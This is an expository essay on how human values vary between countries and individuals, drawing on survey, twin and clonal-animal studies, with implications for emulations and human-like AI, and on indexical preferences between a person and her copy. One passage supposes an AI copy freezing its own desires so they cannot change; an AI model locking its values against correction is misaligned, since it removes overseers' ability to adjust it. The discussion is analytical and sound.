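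A share of 10% or 15% is hard to judge without a comparison. *Examining Variability in Values Attributed to Culture* (Ng, Woo and colleagues, 2016) compares values with personality, since few people think that culture determines whether someone is outgoing or anxious. It groups 144,857 workers by language instead of country, into 31 major groups. Language explained 7% to 17% of the variation in values and 3% to 12% of the variation in personality traits. The difference was not large enough to support the idea that culture determines values much more strongly than it determines personality. If the groups had been countries, shares of 7% and 17% would make the typical gap in values between people from different countries 4% and 10% larger than the gap between compatriots. But a language group can combine several nations, and workers are not a cross-section of any of them, so these figures are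 only a rough guide to national differences.

Work values show a similar pattern. The Dutch psychologist Geert Hofstede, whose research tradition did most to popularise the idea of national cultures, described countries by their scores on a few dimensions. *Differences in work values* (2014) used individual-level data on Hofstede's values, which earlier researchers had lacked, and found that about 85% of the variation was within countries. It also cites an earlier finding by Gerhart and Fang that values differ more between organisations than between countries. A manager may therefore have to adjust more when moving from a bank to a charity in the same town than when moving to a bank abroad.

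Hanel (2016), in the Cardiff University doctoral thesis *Human values and value instantiations*, measured how similar groups of people are. Psychologists usually report whether two groups differ by more than chance would produce, and with enough respondents almost any two groups will. Hanel compared groups by gender, age, education, income, religion and nation on 22 measures, including values, trust and moral attitudes. Among 86,272 people, the average similarity between two groups was above 90%, and a second study of 54,082 people gave the same result. In one example, the moral attitudes of Britons and Eastern Europeans were 84% similar, even though the difference between them was highly statistically significant.

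The agreement between countries about values such as "freedom" and "creativity" appears to be real, and not just a result of how abstract the words are, at least in Brazil, India and the United Kingdom. Hanel asked people in these countries for examples of what the values meant to them. There were some national differences. Britons, for instance, were more likely than Brazilians to connect creativity with art and not with science. But people within each country differed more from one another than the countries did.

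### The same types of people in every country

Two people may differ little on each value taken separately yet have quite different patterns of values. Magun and colleagues therefore sorted people into types by their overall pattern. They used answers from 61,299 people in 33 European countries (counting Israel and Turkey), most of whom the European Social Survey had interviewed in 2008 and 2009. Each respondent read 21 short descriptions of people with different priorities and rated how much each person described was like them, from "very much like me" to "not like me at all".

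Magun and his colleagues used latent class analysis, a statistical method that looks for a small number of hidden groups that could have produced the answers, and found six. These differed in which values people put first and in how strongly they preferred those values to the rest. The largest group, with 38% of Europeans, had the weakest preferences, which surprised the researchers. In many disputes about values, the loudest people may be unusual in how much more they care about one value than another.

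All six types were present in all 33 countries, but countries differed in how common each type was. People in Nordic and Western European countries were spread more evenly over the types, while those in post-communist and Mediterranean countries were more concentrated in some of them. A Swede may therefore share a type with a Bulgarian but not with a sibling. Earlier work by Magun and Rudnev had shown that national averages in Europe differed much less than individuals within each country did. This contradicts Inglehart and Welzel's claim in the case of Europe, but it does not settle the matter for the whole world, where differences in wealth and religion are larger.

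Nationality would therefore be a poor guide to the values of a person's copy. Someone who wanted an emulation with strong concern for strangers would do far better to look for the right person than the right country. The same evidence is less reassuring about a machine that grows up among people. If its values varied as human values do, raising it in a country with agreeable average values would rule out few of the value patterns found elsewhere, because nearly all of them exist in that country too.

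### Could the questionnaires exaggerate disagreement among compatriots?

Some of the variation within countries is not disagreement at all. A respondent may misread a question, tick the wrong box or answer differently on a bad day. Such errors mostly average out over a thousand respondents, so they add little to *B*, but they inflate the differences between individuals. *Differences in work values* makes this point in a note. If *E* is the variance due to error and *W* now stands only for real differences between compatriots, the share that researchers measure is

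*B* / (*B* + *W* + *E*)

and the true share is larger. To find it, one divides the measured share by the fraction of the total variance that is not error. The table shows how much difference this would make for some of the shares above, under two assumed levels of error. The figures in brackets are the extra distance between two foreigners, compared with two compatriots.

| Measured share | If there is no error | If 30% of the variance is error | If half the variance is error |
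|---|---|---|---|
| 7% | 7% (4% further apart) | 10% (5%) | 14% (8%) |
| 10% | 10% (5%) | 14% (8%) | 20% (12%) |
| 15% | 15% (8%) | 21% (13%) | 30% (20%) |
| 17% | 17% (10%) | 24% (15%) | 34% (23%) |

Correcting for measurement error can thus double the share of variation that lies between countries without making it a majority. Even if half of all the variation in work values were noise, 70% of the real variation would still lie within countries. The correction is a reason to distrust claims that nationality hardly matters, but it still doesn't support the claim that national differences are much larger than individual ones.

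People also use rating scales differently. One respondent calls everything "very important" and another never goes above the middle. These habits inflate the measured variation within countries if they differ among compatriots, and between countries if they differ from one country to another. Researchers usually correct for this by subtracting each person's average rating from all of that person's answers. Someone who gives security 6 and averages 5 then gets the same score for security, +1, as someone who gives it 4 and averages 3. The corrected scores show which values a person puts first, but no longer how much he cares about values in general.

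Psychologists disagree about whether that loss matters. *A New Empirical Approach to Intercultural Comparisons of Value Preferences* (2020) accepts evidence that a person's average rating is meaningful and doesn't just reflect a habit of rating everything high or low. It still makes the correction, following Schwartz, because people use their values to make trade-offs. This is mostly right if the question is whether two minds would choose alike, since a choice between liberty and security depends on their relative weight. But the correction would also make someone who cares deeply about their values look identical to someone who barely cares about them, if both had the same priorities.

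People may also judge themselves against their neighbours, which would hide national differences rather than create them. A fairly obedient man in a very obedient village may call himself independent, while someone just like him in a rebellious city calls himself obedient. If everyone did this, national averages would look alike even where behaviour was very different. Fischer and Schwartz examined whether this or differences in answering style could explain their results, and ruled out both.

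It is harder to be sure that a set of questions measures the same thing everywhere. Rudnev's *Relations between values vary with economic development* compared two groups of values across European countries: openness to change, which includes independence and excitement, and self-enhancement, which includes power and achievement. In France, people who cared more about one group tended to care less about the other, while in Slovakia they tended to care more about both. Rudnev found that these correlations varied with a country's economic development, and suggests that wealth gives people the means to develop more complex sets of values, in which one value depends less on another. If so, people with the same score for ambition may have different outlooks in different countries. A single between-country share does not measure that kind of difference, because it is calculated for one value at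 a time.

### Is a nation still a unit of culture?

A set of values can identify a person's nationality fairly well even if no single value does. Suppose that 10% of the variation in each of 40 values is between countries, and that people's answers are independent of one another. Someone who knew two countries' averages and had to guess which of the two a stranger came from would be right about 59% of the time from one answer, 77% from 10 answers, and 93% from all 40. Real answers are correlated, so each additional answer would help less than this.

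People's values can reveal their nationality even if they disagree with foreigners only slightly more than with compatriots. In this example, the typical distance between two people from different nations, counting all 40 values together, is only 5% greater than between two compatriots. Each additional value adds evidence about nationality, but also adds disagreement among compatriots.

The distinction between averages and individuals explains a result that defenders of national culture have emphasised. Minkov and Hofstede grouped regions by their average values and found that regions of the same country often clustered together. They concluded that the nation was still a defensible unit for studying culture. Magun and colleagues object that their analysis compared only regional averages and ignored differences between individuals.

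Both can be right. Suppose differences between countries account for 10% of the variance in values, and each region has a thousand respondents. The random error in a regional average would then be about a tenth of the typical difference between countries. If regions within a country did not differ, they would group together almost perfectly, even though people from different countries would be only 5% further apart than compatriots. The grouping of regions is therefore good evidence that national differences exist, but poor evidence that they are large for any given person.

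A deeper dispute is whether the average of people's values can represent a culture at all. *A New Empirical Approach to Intercultural Comparisons of Value Preferences* compares averaging the people of a country to adding up the items on a psychological test. Psychologists combine test items into one score only after checking that people who score high on one tend to score high on the others. Researchers who average the people of a country rarely check whether those people have similar priorities. Often they do not, since people at opposite points of Schwartz's circle have nearly opposite priorities, and their average describes neither of them.

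They instead count people by type. For each of Schwartz's ten values, they work out the ideal ranking for someone who puts that value first, with its neighbours on the circle next and its opposites last. They assign each respondent to the ranking that fits best, unless none fits well, and then describe a country by how common each type is. This method shows how people within a country disagree, which an average would hide.

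Schwartz continues to compare nations because he regards a culture as something people live in rather than a set of values they all have. In a 2014 definition quoted in the same article, he calls culture a "latent, hypothetical construct" that researchers can infer only from its manifestations, which include survey answers, written works and the ideas that members of a society pass on to one another. Two neighbouring countries may therefore have quite different schools and laws even if the range of values among their people is largely the same.

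A small difference in average opinion between two countries can lead to opposite laws, because each government makes one decision for everyone. Suppose 45% of people in one country and 55% in another want to ban alcohol, and each country follows its majority. The between-country share of the variation in opinion is only 1%. Two people from the same country disagree about the ban 49.5% of the time, and two people from different countries disagree 50.5% of the time. Yet only the second country bans alcohol.

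Schwartz's reply therefore doesn't undermine the evidence about individuals. But it does show that overlap between two populations' values is weak evidence of what will happen to them. Even if two groups of people, or of human-like machines, have much the same values, we still need to ask how each group makes its decisions.

### Important to whom?

All of these figures miss some sources of conflict, because respondents say what is important to them but not for whom they want it. In the portrait questionnaire, a respondent might read about someone who thinks it is important to live in safe surroundings, and then say how much that person resembles him. Suppose two farmers on opposite banks of a river both answer "very much like me". The survey would record no difference between them, but each wants a higher embankment on his own side, which would send the next flood over the other's fields.

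People who agree on the importance of benevolence, as most do, can also have conflicting goals. Two mothers who both rank it first may each want the last place at the same school for her own child.

It can also be a mistake to infer conflict from different answers. A woman who craves novelty and a neighbour who likes his routine are at opposite ends of one of Schwartz's dimensions, but they may never come into conflict.

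## Why do people with the same kind of brain value different things?

A woman who craves novelty and a neighbour who likes his routine have brains of the same design. Both felt hunger and pain and wanted approval before they could talk, and neither was born with an opinion about routine. If one design can produce both of them, it can also produce machines that disagree with each other and with most people. How much those machines' values would differ depends on where human differences come from.

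### How a drive becomes a value

In *Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires*, the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes divides human motivation into two parts. The first is a set of innate drives that supply reward. These make pain bad and eating when hungry good, and they include social drives that make some dealings with other people pleasant and others painful. The second is a learning system that forms desires from whatever has been rewarding. Someone who tries a new activity and enjoys it will want to do it again, while someone who becomes depressed may stop enjoying an old hobby and stop wanting to do it. Learning that Kampala is the capital of Uganda changes a person's beliefs but not what they want.

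A simple rule for this kind of learning is

new want = old want + *a* × (reward − old want)

where *a*, a number between 0 and 1, sets how fast the learner changes. Byrnes has in mind a more elaborate version, temporal-difference learning, which also takes account of the later rewards that an action is likely to lead to.

Suppose two girls have the same love of approval, an *a* of 0.2, and no feelings about singing in public. The first sings at five concerts, and each time the applause gives her a reward of 1. Her want to sing rises to 0.67. The second has a cold at her first concert and people laugh, which gives her a reward of −1 and lowers her want to −0.2. Five more concerts with applause would raise it to 0.61, but she refuses to sing again, so it stays at −0.2. Twenty years later, the first may think of performing as part of who she is, while the second may prize her privacy.

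A want can preserve itself in this way because it affects which rewards a person encounters. People sometimes use this deliberately, as Byrnes does when he avoids cigarettes so that he won't come to crave them. Some learned reactions also produce evidence that seems to confirm them. A strong fear of spiders can make a garden spider seem dangerous, so the fear may survive thousands of harmless encounters. Byrnes expects that, without such obstacles, continued learning would bring a learner's wants ever closer to what its drives reward, so two learners with the same drives would come to want much the same kinds of things. Human learning stops well short of that point, so the order in which people learn things affects what they end up wanting.

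Concern for distant strangers is harder to explain than a love of singing, since the strangers never reward anyone for it. Byrnes's account starts with crude detectors in a baby's brainstem for faces, human voices and certain kinds of touch. While these are active, the brain trains a second detector to recognise other signs of a person, and eventually to respond to the mere thought of one. The drive behind compassion then makes the thought of someone suffering unpleasant, much as stubbing a toe is. When nobody is present, the second detector still responds to thoughts of people but stops learning. A child who gets away with wronging an absent friend therefore doesn't learn that absent people don't matter.

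By adulthood, the learned detector responds to beings that the inborn ones would miss. Byrnes imagines a supernatural being that offers his spouse a bubble tea if he lets it vaporise a planet of peaceful aliens, so far away that nobody would ever know. He would refuse even if the aliens had no faces and talked by gurgling, because the thought of their deaths would distress him. He admits that this account of the brain is simplified and that parts of it are hypotheses.

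One of Byrnes's readers thought that he gave innate drives too much credit and culture too little. The reader wrote that for most of history, people lived alongside slaves and watched them suffer, and almost nobody objected. Hardly anyone before the eighteenth century had the intuitions behind utilitarianism, which counts everyone's welfare equally, but some people now have them after spending years with the idea. The reader may have overstated how rare the early objectors were, but the argument is compatible with the two-part picture. An abolitionist and a slave owner could have been born with the same capacity for compassion and learned different lessons about whose suffering counts.

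### What identical twins disagree about

Identical twins are closer to being functionally identical than any other two people. They have the same genes and usually the same parents, school and neighborhood, so any remaining disagreements must have some other source.

Researchers compare them with fraternal twins, who also grow up together but on average share only half of the genes that vary between people. *Justice sensitivity is undergirded by separate heritable motivations* explains how this comparison splits the variation in a trait into three shares, which add up to 1. *A* is the share due to genes, *C* is the share due to everything else that makes twins alike, such as their home, and *E* is the share due to whatever makes identical twins different. The correlation between twins is 1 if they always match and 0 if they are no more alike than strangers. In the simplest model,

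*r*<sub>identical</sub> = *A* + *C*

*r*<sub>fraternal</sub> = *A*/2 + *C*

Subtracting the second line from the first and doubling the result gives the heritability, which is the fraction of the variation that comes from genetic differences:

*A* = 2 × (*r*<sub>identical</sub> − *r*<sub>fraternal</sub>)

The share that identical twins do not have in common is simply *E* = 1 − *r*<sub>identical</sub>.

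Kandler, Instinske and Bell (2025), in *Sources of Differences in Right-Wing Authoritarianism and Social Dominance Orientation*, quote correlations from an earlier study of two political outlooks. Right-wing authoritarianism is a preference for collective security and established convention over social change. Social dominance orientation is a preference for ranking some groups above others, with one's own group favoured. The earlier researchers had corrected the correlations for measurement error, partly by asking acquaintances to rate the twins as well. Applying the formulas gives these shares:

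| | Identical twins | Fraternal twins | *A* | *C* | *E* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Authoritarianism | 0.88 | 0.60 | 56% | 32% | 12% |
| Social dominance | 0.66 | 0.62 | 8% | 58% | 34% |

The simple formula assumes that couples pair up at random, but the twins' parents resembled each other, with correlations of 0.45 and 0.42. When parents are alike in this way, fraternal twins share more of the relevant genes, while identical twins share all of theirs either way. The table therefore understates *A* and overstates *C*, but *E* is unaffected.

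Heritability is the share of the differences between people that comes from genetic differences. Genes build human eyes, but nearly everyone is born with two, so differences in the number of eyes come mostly from accidents and have a heritability near zero. Similarly, a drive that everyone had at the same strength would add nothing to the heritability of values, however much it shaped those values.

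*Beyond culture and the family* (2020) reviewed all the published twin studies of values and found statistically significant heritabilities ranging from 24.5% to 85.7%. That range excludes estimates too small or too uncertain to reach significance, so it probably overstates how heritable values are. The environment family members share generally had weaker effects, while influences they do not share contributed to every value. A study of 399 pairs of twins aged seven to 11 and their parents, whose abstract appears in *All in the genes dba All in the family* (2017), found that children's values resembled their parents' mainly because of their common genes. But the largest source of variation was whatever family members did not share.

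Political attitudes follow a similar pattern. Alford, Funk and Hibbing (2005), in *Are Political Orientations Genetically Transmitted?*, compared identical and fraternal twins in the United States. According to The Wilson Quarterly's *Voting Your Genes*, nearly 4,500 pairs reacted to 28 short terms, such as "school prayer". Genes mattered more for these attitudes than for which party people identified with. *Genetic influences on political ideologies* (2014), which combined data from five democracies, predicts that the genetic part consists of thousands of variants with very small effects. We would expect this if people have the same kind of brain but inherit small differences in how it responds. A person may inherit a slightly stronger reaction to threat or a slightly weaker taste for novelty, rather than conservatism as a whole.

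Small inherited leanings can grow because people choose much of their own experience. A cautious young man who leaves home may choose friends and newspapers that reinforce his caution. *Genes, Culture and Conservatism* reports that genetic influence on conservatism appeared only after age 20, which this process could explain. Kandler and colleagues expected a similar rise in genetic influence between ages 15 and 27 but did not find one, so the explanation remains uncertain.

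Critics dispute how much of twins' similarity comes from genes. *Twin Studies of Political Behavior* questions the method's assumptions, including that people treat identical twins no more alike than fraternal ones. Smith, Alford and colleagues (2012) tested purely environmental explanations of twins' political similarity and found little support for them. *Twin heritability models can tell you whatever you want to hear* adds that culture can pass down a family in the same pattern as genes, and that in such cases only data from separated families can distinguish the two. The Minnesota study of twins who grew up apart put the heritability of conservatism at 0.56, which favours a genetic contribution. None of these criticisms changes how much identical twins differ, which researchers can observe directly.

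In a large Australian sample, the identical-twin correlation for conservatism was 0.60 among men and 0.64 among women. When the correlation is *r*, the typical gap between twins is √(1 − *r*) times the typical gap between two people picked at random, so the Australian twins were still about 60% as far apart as strangers. The corrected correlations in the table give 35% for authoritarianism and 58% for social dominance. People who share their genes and their home are therefore much closer in their values than random people from the same country, but on some values the typical gap is still more than half as large.

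Some of that distance is measurement error, which counts towards *E*. If error made up 20% of the variation in the Australian men's answers, their true correlation would be 0.60 / 0.80, or 0.75, and *E* would fall from 40% to 25%.

Kandler and colleagues therefore checked how much of *E* remains after correcting for measurement error. They used 1,198 complete pairs of German twins, together with parents and other siblings. They estimated each outlook from what the answers to its four questions had in common, which removes errors specific to one question. Influences unique to the individual still accounted for 37% of the variation in social dominance and 14% in authoritarianism, close to the figures in the table. Each person answered only once, so a bad mood that affected all four answers would still look like a real difference. But the earlier study had ratings from acquaintances, whose moods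 would not have matched the twins', and it gave nearly the same result. Error seems to account for some of the disagreement between identical twins but not all of it, at least on social dominance.

### Identical animals in the same conditions

Twin studies cannot reveal what *E* consists of, because nobody can control everything that happens to a child. Biologists can control much more of what happens to an animal. In 2013, Freund and colleagues published an experiment on 40 female mice so inbred that they were almost genetically identical (Science in the Classroom reprints the paper with notes as *New neurons stand out from the crowd*). The mice lived together for three months in one enclosure, which National Geographic describes as six feet square and six feet tall, with five levels, tubes, nesting boxes and flower pots. Twenty antennas tracked a tag in each mouse.

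The researchers measured how widely each mouse explored by its "roaming entropy". If *p<sub>i</sub>* is the fraction of its time that a mouse spends near antenna *i*, its entropy is

−Σ *p<sub>i</sub>* log *p<sub>i</sub>*

This is zero for a mouse that never leaves one antenna, and highest for a mouse that divides its time equally among all 20.

The mice became more different in how much they roamed. The variance of their cumulative scores was 22 times as large at the end as after the first of four periods. Much of this increase occurred because each score is a running total. If every mouse had kept roaming at its initial level, the differences between totals would still have become four times as large, and the variance 16 times as large. Better evidence that the mice diverged is that a mouse's early roaming did not reliably predict how its roaming would change, although those changes almost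 completely determined its final score. The mice that ended up exploring most were therefore not simply those that had explored most at the start. They also grew more new neurons in the hippocampus, a region important for memory and navigation, but a correlation of 0.46 does not show which caused which.

In a later study, *Selective increases in inter-individual variability in response to environmental enrichment* (2018), Körholz, Zocher and colleagues compared 40 mice in a rich enclosure with 40 in standard cages and found that only some traits varied more between individuals in the rich enclosure.

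Each mouse's environment also included the other mice, so one may have become timid because another bullied it. *Social interactions impact on the dopaminergic system and drive individuality* (Torquet, Marti et al., 2018) reports that inbred mice kept in large groups developed differences in social behaviour, activity and cognition. It links these differences to the effect of social contact on the dopamine system. Many neuroscientists believe that dopamine carries the signal the brain uses to learn from reward, so this experiment is more directly relevant to motivation than a measure of roaming is.

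Bierbach, Laskowski and Wolf (2017), in *Behavioural individuality in clonal fish arises despite near-identical rearing conditions*, also raised some animals without social contact. They used the Amazon molly, an all-female fish whose daughters are clones of their mother. They put some fish into separate compartments on the day they were born, with the same water, temperature and food. Others first spent seven or 28 days in groups of four. At seven weeks, each of the 94 fish swam alone in an unfamiliar tank four times, and a computer measured how far it swam in five minutes.

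Stable differences between individuals accounted for about 30% of the variation. Bierbach and colleagues calculated this the same way as the between-country share, with individual fish in place of countries and repeated trials in place of citizens. Errors in a single trial count as variation within a fish, so they cannot explain the result. Fish that had lived in groups differed from each other no more than fish that had always been alone. The clones also varied about as much as fish the researchers had previously studied from a related species whose members differ genetically.

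Bierbach and colleagues could not rule out that tiny differences in smells, water or food made the isolated clones differ. A fish that found food a little sooner might have explored a little more, and so found food sooner again. The same genes may also have been more active in some fish than in others.

*Born This Way* (Gallagher, Perkes and colleagues, 2026) tracked 107 clonal mollies for their first four weeks of life, recording their positions every second for 12 hours a day. Half of the tanks received water carrying the scent of a predator. Fish in that water swam more slowly and stayed closer to shelter on average, but they differed from one another as much as the fish in clean water did. About 66% of the variation in swimming speed depended on which mother a fish came from, even though the mothers were also clones and their own speed did not predict their daughters'. The mother accounted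 for only 2% of the variation in time near shelter, while differences between individual fish accounted for 27%.

Gallagher and colleagues conclude that individuality begins before birth. The effect of mothers on speed supports this. But individual fish behaved rather inconsistently at first and became more distinctive over the month, so events after birth may also have contributed. *The emergence and development of behavioral individuality in clonal fish* similarly argues that the fish are born unique but can still change.

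Nobody knows whether small accidents affect human values as much as they affect how far a fish swims, which is not itself a value. People have far more to learn than fish, so there are more ways for chance to make them differ. But people also have parents and neighbours who steer them back towards common norms.

### Which differences would a machine have?

People's values differ because of inherited settings, environment, and chance in development. In an AI with the same architecture, engineers would choose the settings. If they gave every machine the same ones, the machines would be something like clones. They would be more similar to one another than people are, but that wouldn't make them more like humanity as a whole.

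Differences in environment would remain, and could be much larger than any in the twin studies. Those studies found that the shared home had a weak effect among ordinary families, nearly all of which feed their children, talk to them and scold them. That finding gives no reason to think a childhood in a data centre would have a weak effect. The innate person detectors in Byrnes's account also need faces and voices to respond to. Without faces and voices, a machine might have the drive behind compassion but never learn to direct it at anybody.

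Engineers could largely remove chance, which the biologists could not. A program's random choices usually come from a starting number called a seed, and two runs with the same seed and inputs will match if the hardware is suitably controlled. Byrnes notes that if some of an AI's desires became fixed early, which ones did might depend on details as small as the seed. Reusing the seed would then give every machine the same early desires, good or bad. Small differences could start to accumulate again once the machines had separate conversations or bodies.

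An exact copy of an adult starts in the state that the original's inherited settings, childhood and chance events have already shaped. Only later experience and chance can make the two differ.

Nobody has copied a person, so we can only guess how quickly a copy and the original would diverge. The mice diverged within three months, but they were young and had few fixed habits. The German twins are better evidence about people, and they show no sign of diverging steadily. Pairs aged about 27 were no less alike in social dominance than pairs aged about 15, and they were more alike in authoritarianism. However, the two age groups were made up of different pairs, and the twins in each pair had grown up in the same home. If an adult's copy had a similar job, friends and body, its values might stay close to the original's for years.

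A copy running as software would probably live differently from the original person. Suppose a nurse goes home after her brain is scanned, while her copy wakes up in a computer. The nurse still gets tired, eats with her family and hears patients thank her. Her copy has the same drives but may have none of the experiences that used to satisfy them, and it may have new experiences, such as working for months without sleep. By the learning rule above, the copy's wants will change if the rewards that sustained them stop, even if those wants were identical to the nurse's at first.

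The copy might also be able to prevent that change. Byrnes points out that an AI could adjust the rate at which its own desires change, whereas people would need brain surgery to do so. Someone devoted to preventing nuclear war would refuse a drug that made him content with the world as it is, and a copy of him could go further and set *a* to zero for that desire. But people often welcome changes in what they want, and regard themselves as older and wiser. A copy that froze its values would keep the values the original had on the day of the scan, while the original's went on changing.

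## What happens to a preference about oneself when another mind has it?

Two minds can conflict even if their values never diverge. Suppose a laboratory makes an exact copy of an actress, in a body like hers, and neither woman's values change afterwards. Their theatre is casting a play with one leading part. Both women think "I want that part" and want it equally strongly. But they want different outcomes, because each woman's "I" refers to herself.

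Philosophers call words such as "I", "here" and "now" indexicals, because what they refer to depends on who uses them, where and when. Similarly, what an indexical preference is about depends on who holds it.

### Why a name cannot replace "I"

In *The Problem of the Essential Indexical* (1979), the philosopher John Perry describes following a trail of sugar around a supermarket, looking for the shopper with the torn sack. The trail grew thicker with each lap, and eventually he realised that he was that shopper. He had believed all along, correctly, that the shopper with the torn sack was making a mess. But he stopped and straightened the sack in his own cart only when he came to believe something he would have expressed as "I am making a mess".

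Perry argues that no name or description could replace "I" in this explanation. Believing "John Perry is making a mess" would make him check his own cart only if he also believed "I am John Perry", which contains "I" again. If there had been mirrors at the ends of the aisle, he might have seen his reflection, mistaken it for another shopper and said "he is making a mess". He would then have had a true belief about the right man, but would have walked faster to catch him.

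Perry therefore distinguishes the state a believer is in from what he believes by being in it. All well-meaning shoppers who are ready to say "I am making a mess" are in the same state, which leads each to check his or her own cart, but each has a belief about a different person. A change of circumstances can also make a belief false while the state stays the same. Perry's example is Rip Van Winkle, who wakes after twenty years still believing that he is a young man. The actress's copy might similarly wake up believing that she has a filling in a back tooth, when only the original has one.

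Some philosophers deny that indexicals have this special role. Cappelen and Dever argued in 2013 that the entire topic is an illusion. *Some comments on Revisiting the Essential Indexical* says that Perry demolished their argument. In *Are There Essential Indexicals?* (2022), Perry still maintains that essential indexicals exist, at least in the sense he originally meant. The conflict between the actresses does not depend on who is right, because it requires only that each woman tries to get the part for a different person.

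### Three ways of wanting the same part

The actress could have three different wants about the leading part, and only the third would set her against her copy. She might want it to go to the best performer in the company, whoever that is. Philosophers call this a want *de dicto*, because it picks out its object by a description. She might want it to go to her friend Nina, even after hearing someone better. This is a want *de re*, directed at a specific person. Or she might want the part for herself, which is a want *de se*.

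A copy of a woman auditioning for a part would have the same preferences as she does. If both women want the best performer to get the part, or both want Nina to get it, they want the same outcome. They compete only if each wants the part for herself.

A want can be about oneself without being de se. Suppose the actress hears a recording of an audition, does not recognise her own voice, and decides that the woman she hears must have the part. She now wants a specific person, who is in fact herself, to have the part, but she does not yet want it for herself. If the copy hears the same recording and also fails to recognise the voice, the copy will want the original to have the part too.

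Wants about one's family can also be indexical, but whose family they concern depends on whether the other mind is an exact copy or a machine that shares only the human architecture. If the actress has children, her copy remembers the same children and presumably loves them, so both women want those children to thrive, though they may still disagree about who takes them to school. A human-like machine with its own upbringing would have no such memories. If it wanted "that my children thrive", it would want this for different children, or perhaps for copies of itself.

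Indexical preferences are not always selfish. *What Would Lewis Do?* quotes the philosopher David Lewis, who wrote in 1986, "Of course our moral aims are egocentric." He had in mind people who think of morality in terms of honour, loyalty, affection or duty. A man who has promised to visit a sick friend wants to keep his own promise, and would not think it just as good to break it if that led a stranger to keep one. Two people with the same sense of duty would therefore each want to keep a different promise.

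### How to include the holder in a preference

Lewis (1979), in *Attitudes De Dicto and De Se*, takes from Perry the example of Heimson, a madman who believes he is David Hume. Heimson's head may match Hume's in every way relevant to what he believes, yet Hume is right and Heimson is wrong. Lewis says that both men believe the same thing, because each attributes to himself the property of being Hume, but only Hume has that property. Lewis treats wanting the same way. Wanting to be healthy is wanting to have the property of being healthy, so two people can share this want even though different events would satisfy it for each of them.

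Perry would say instead that Hume and Heimson are in the same state but believe different things. Lewis thinks Perry's account works as well as his own but is more complicated. On either account, two functionally identical minds are in matching states, but a preference about oneself is about whichever mind has it.

Lewis also shows that someone can have every possible preference about what the world should be like and still have something left to want. He imagines two gods who know everything about their world and want it exactly as it is. One lives on the tallest mountain and throws down manna, and the other lives on the coldest mountain and throws down thunderbolts. Neither knows which god he is, and neither cares much. If one of them began wanting to be the god on the tallest mountain, he would have a new desire without wanting the world to be any different.

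Lewis borrows a way of representing these wants from the American philosopher W. V. Quine, who described a cat that wants to escape a dog by getting onto a roof. Consider a world with two such cats, one safe on a roof and the other in the dog's jaws. Whether the cat would want to be in that world depends on which of the two it would be. So a preference has to rank combinations of a world and someone in it, not worlds alone. Lewis points out that decision theory needs almost no change beyond assigning utilities, the numbers that measure how good each possibility is, to these combinations.

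Let *u*(*w*, *i*) be the value of world *w* to holder *i*. The function *u* describes the holder's character, and *i* identifies the holder from whose position worlds are judged. The actress (*i*) and her exact copy (*j*) have the same *u*, but she ranks worlds by *u*(*w*, *i*) and the copy ranks them by *u*(*w*, *j*).

People also have preferences about worlds in which they don't exist. Nolan (2005), in *Selfless Desires*, objects that Lewis's account misrepresents these preferences. On that account, a want is fulfilled only where the person has the desired property, and people have no properties in a world that doesn't contain them. But a wish for world peace should still favour a peaceful world over a violent one, even if the wisher is in neither. Turner (2009), in *Fitting Attitudes De Dicto and De Se*, solves this by evaluating each world from outside. If a man called Sadsack wishes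 that he did not exist, his wish is fulfilled in any world of which the statement "Sadsack does not exist" is true. The person with the wish determines whom "I" refers to, but need not be in the world being evaluated. The actress's copy can therefore have a view on whether the laboratory should have made her.

### When do two holders agree?

Two holders agree about every outcome, including every gamble between outcomes, only if

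*u*(*w*, *j*) = *a* × *u*(*w*, *i*) + *b*

for every world *w*, where *a* is a positive number. The same *a* and *b* must work for all worlds. They change only the scale and starting point, as in converting Celsius to Fahrenheit, and neither affects what anyone would choose. This assumes that people choose between gambles by their expected utility, which is the average of the utilities weighted by their probabilities.

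Two people can rank certain outcomes in the same order and still disagree about gambles. Suppose two villagers have the same character, in that each cares only about how many hours a week he himself spends fetching water. A dam would save each man ten hours. A well would save one man five hours and the other, who lives closer to the site, eight. Both prefer the dam to the well and the well to nothing. But if the dam has only a 60% chance of being finished and the well is certain, the dam's expected saving is six hours for each man, so the man who lives further away prefers the dam and his neighbour prefers the well. If the neighbour would instead save 20 hours from the dam and ten from the well, double the other man's savings, they would agree about every gamble.

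To see why the condition is necessary, take the worlds that both holders consider best and worst, and any world between them. For some probability *p*, holder *i* is indifferent between getting that world for certain and a gamble that gives the best world with probability *p* and the worst otherwise. If *j* agrees with *i* about all gambles, *j* is indifferent at the same *p*. Both utilities therefore place the world at the same fraction of the distance from worst to best. Since this is true of every world, one utility is a rescaled version of the other.

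Preferences that do not refer to their holder always meet this condition. Indexical preferences can also meet it when two people share a fate. If two climbers are tied together and will both live or both die, each can want only his own survival and they will still agree about every route. They may stop agreeing once one of them can save himself by cutting the rope.

### Dividing food with an exact copy

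Suppose the actress and her copy have ten units of food to divide, and both judge a division by

*u* = ln(own food) + 0.2 × ln(the other's food)

The natural logarithm, ln, makes each extra unit worth less than the one before. The weight of 0.2 means that each woman cares about the other's meal a fifth as much as her own. If she gets *x* units, her utility is highest when a little more food would be worth as much to her on either plate:

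1/*x* = 0.2/(10 − *x*), so *x* = 10/1.2, or about 8.3

Each woman wants 8.3 units for herself and would leave 1.7 for the other. Together they want 16.7 units, but there are only ten. Getting to know each other better would not help, since each already knows the other's character as well as she knows her own.

If *k* is the weight that each woman gives to the other's food, each wants 10/(1 + *k*) units for herself.

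| Weight on the other's food | Wanted for oneself | Left for the other | Total the two want for themselves |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 0 | 20 |
| 0.2 | 8.3 | 1.7 | 16.7 |
| 0.5 | 6.7 | 3.3 | 13.3 |
| 0.9 | 5.3 | 4.7 | 10.5 |
| 1 | 5 | 5 | 10 |
| 2 | 3.3 | 6.7 | 6.7 |

The conflict disappears only at a weight of 1, where both women add the same two logarithms and so give every division the same utility. Multiplying ln *x* + *k* ln *y* by *a* gives ln *y* + *k* ln *x* only if *a* = *k* and *ak* = 1. Then *k*<sup>2</sup> = 1, and the only positive solution is *k* = 1. When the weight is above 1, they still disagree, because each woman wants the other to have the larger share.

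The two women want incompatible things, but they don't have to fight. With the original weight of 0.2, each woman gets a utility of 2.22 from her preferred division, 1.93 from an equal split, and 0.93 from the other woman's preferred division. If the winner of a contest got her preferred division, each woman would rather split the food equally unless she had more than a 77% chance of winning. They can reach a fair bargain without either caring more about the other, but only if neither is much stronger.

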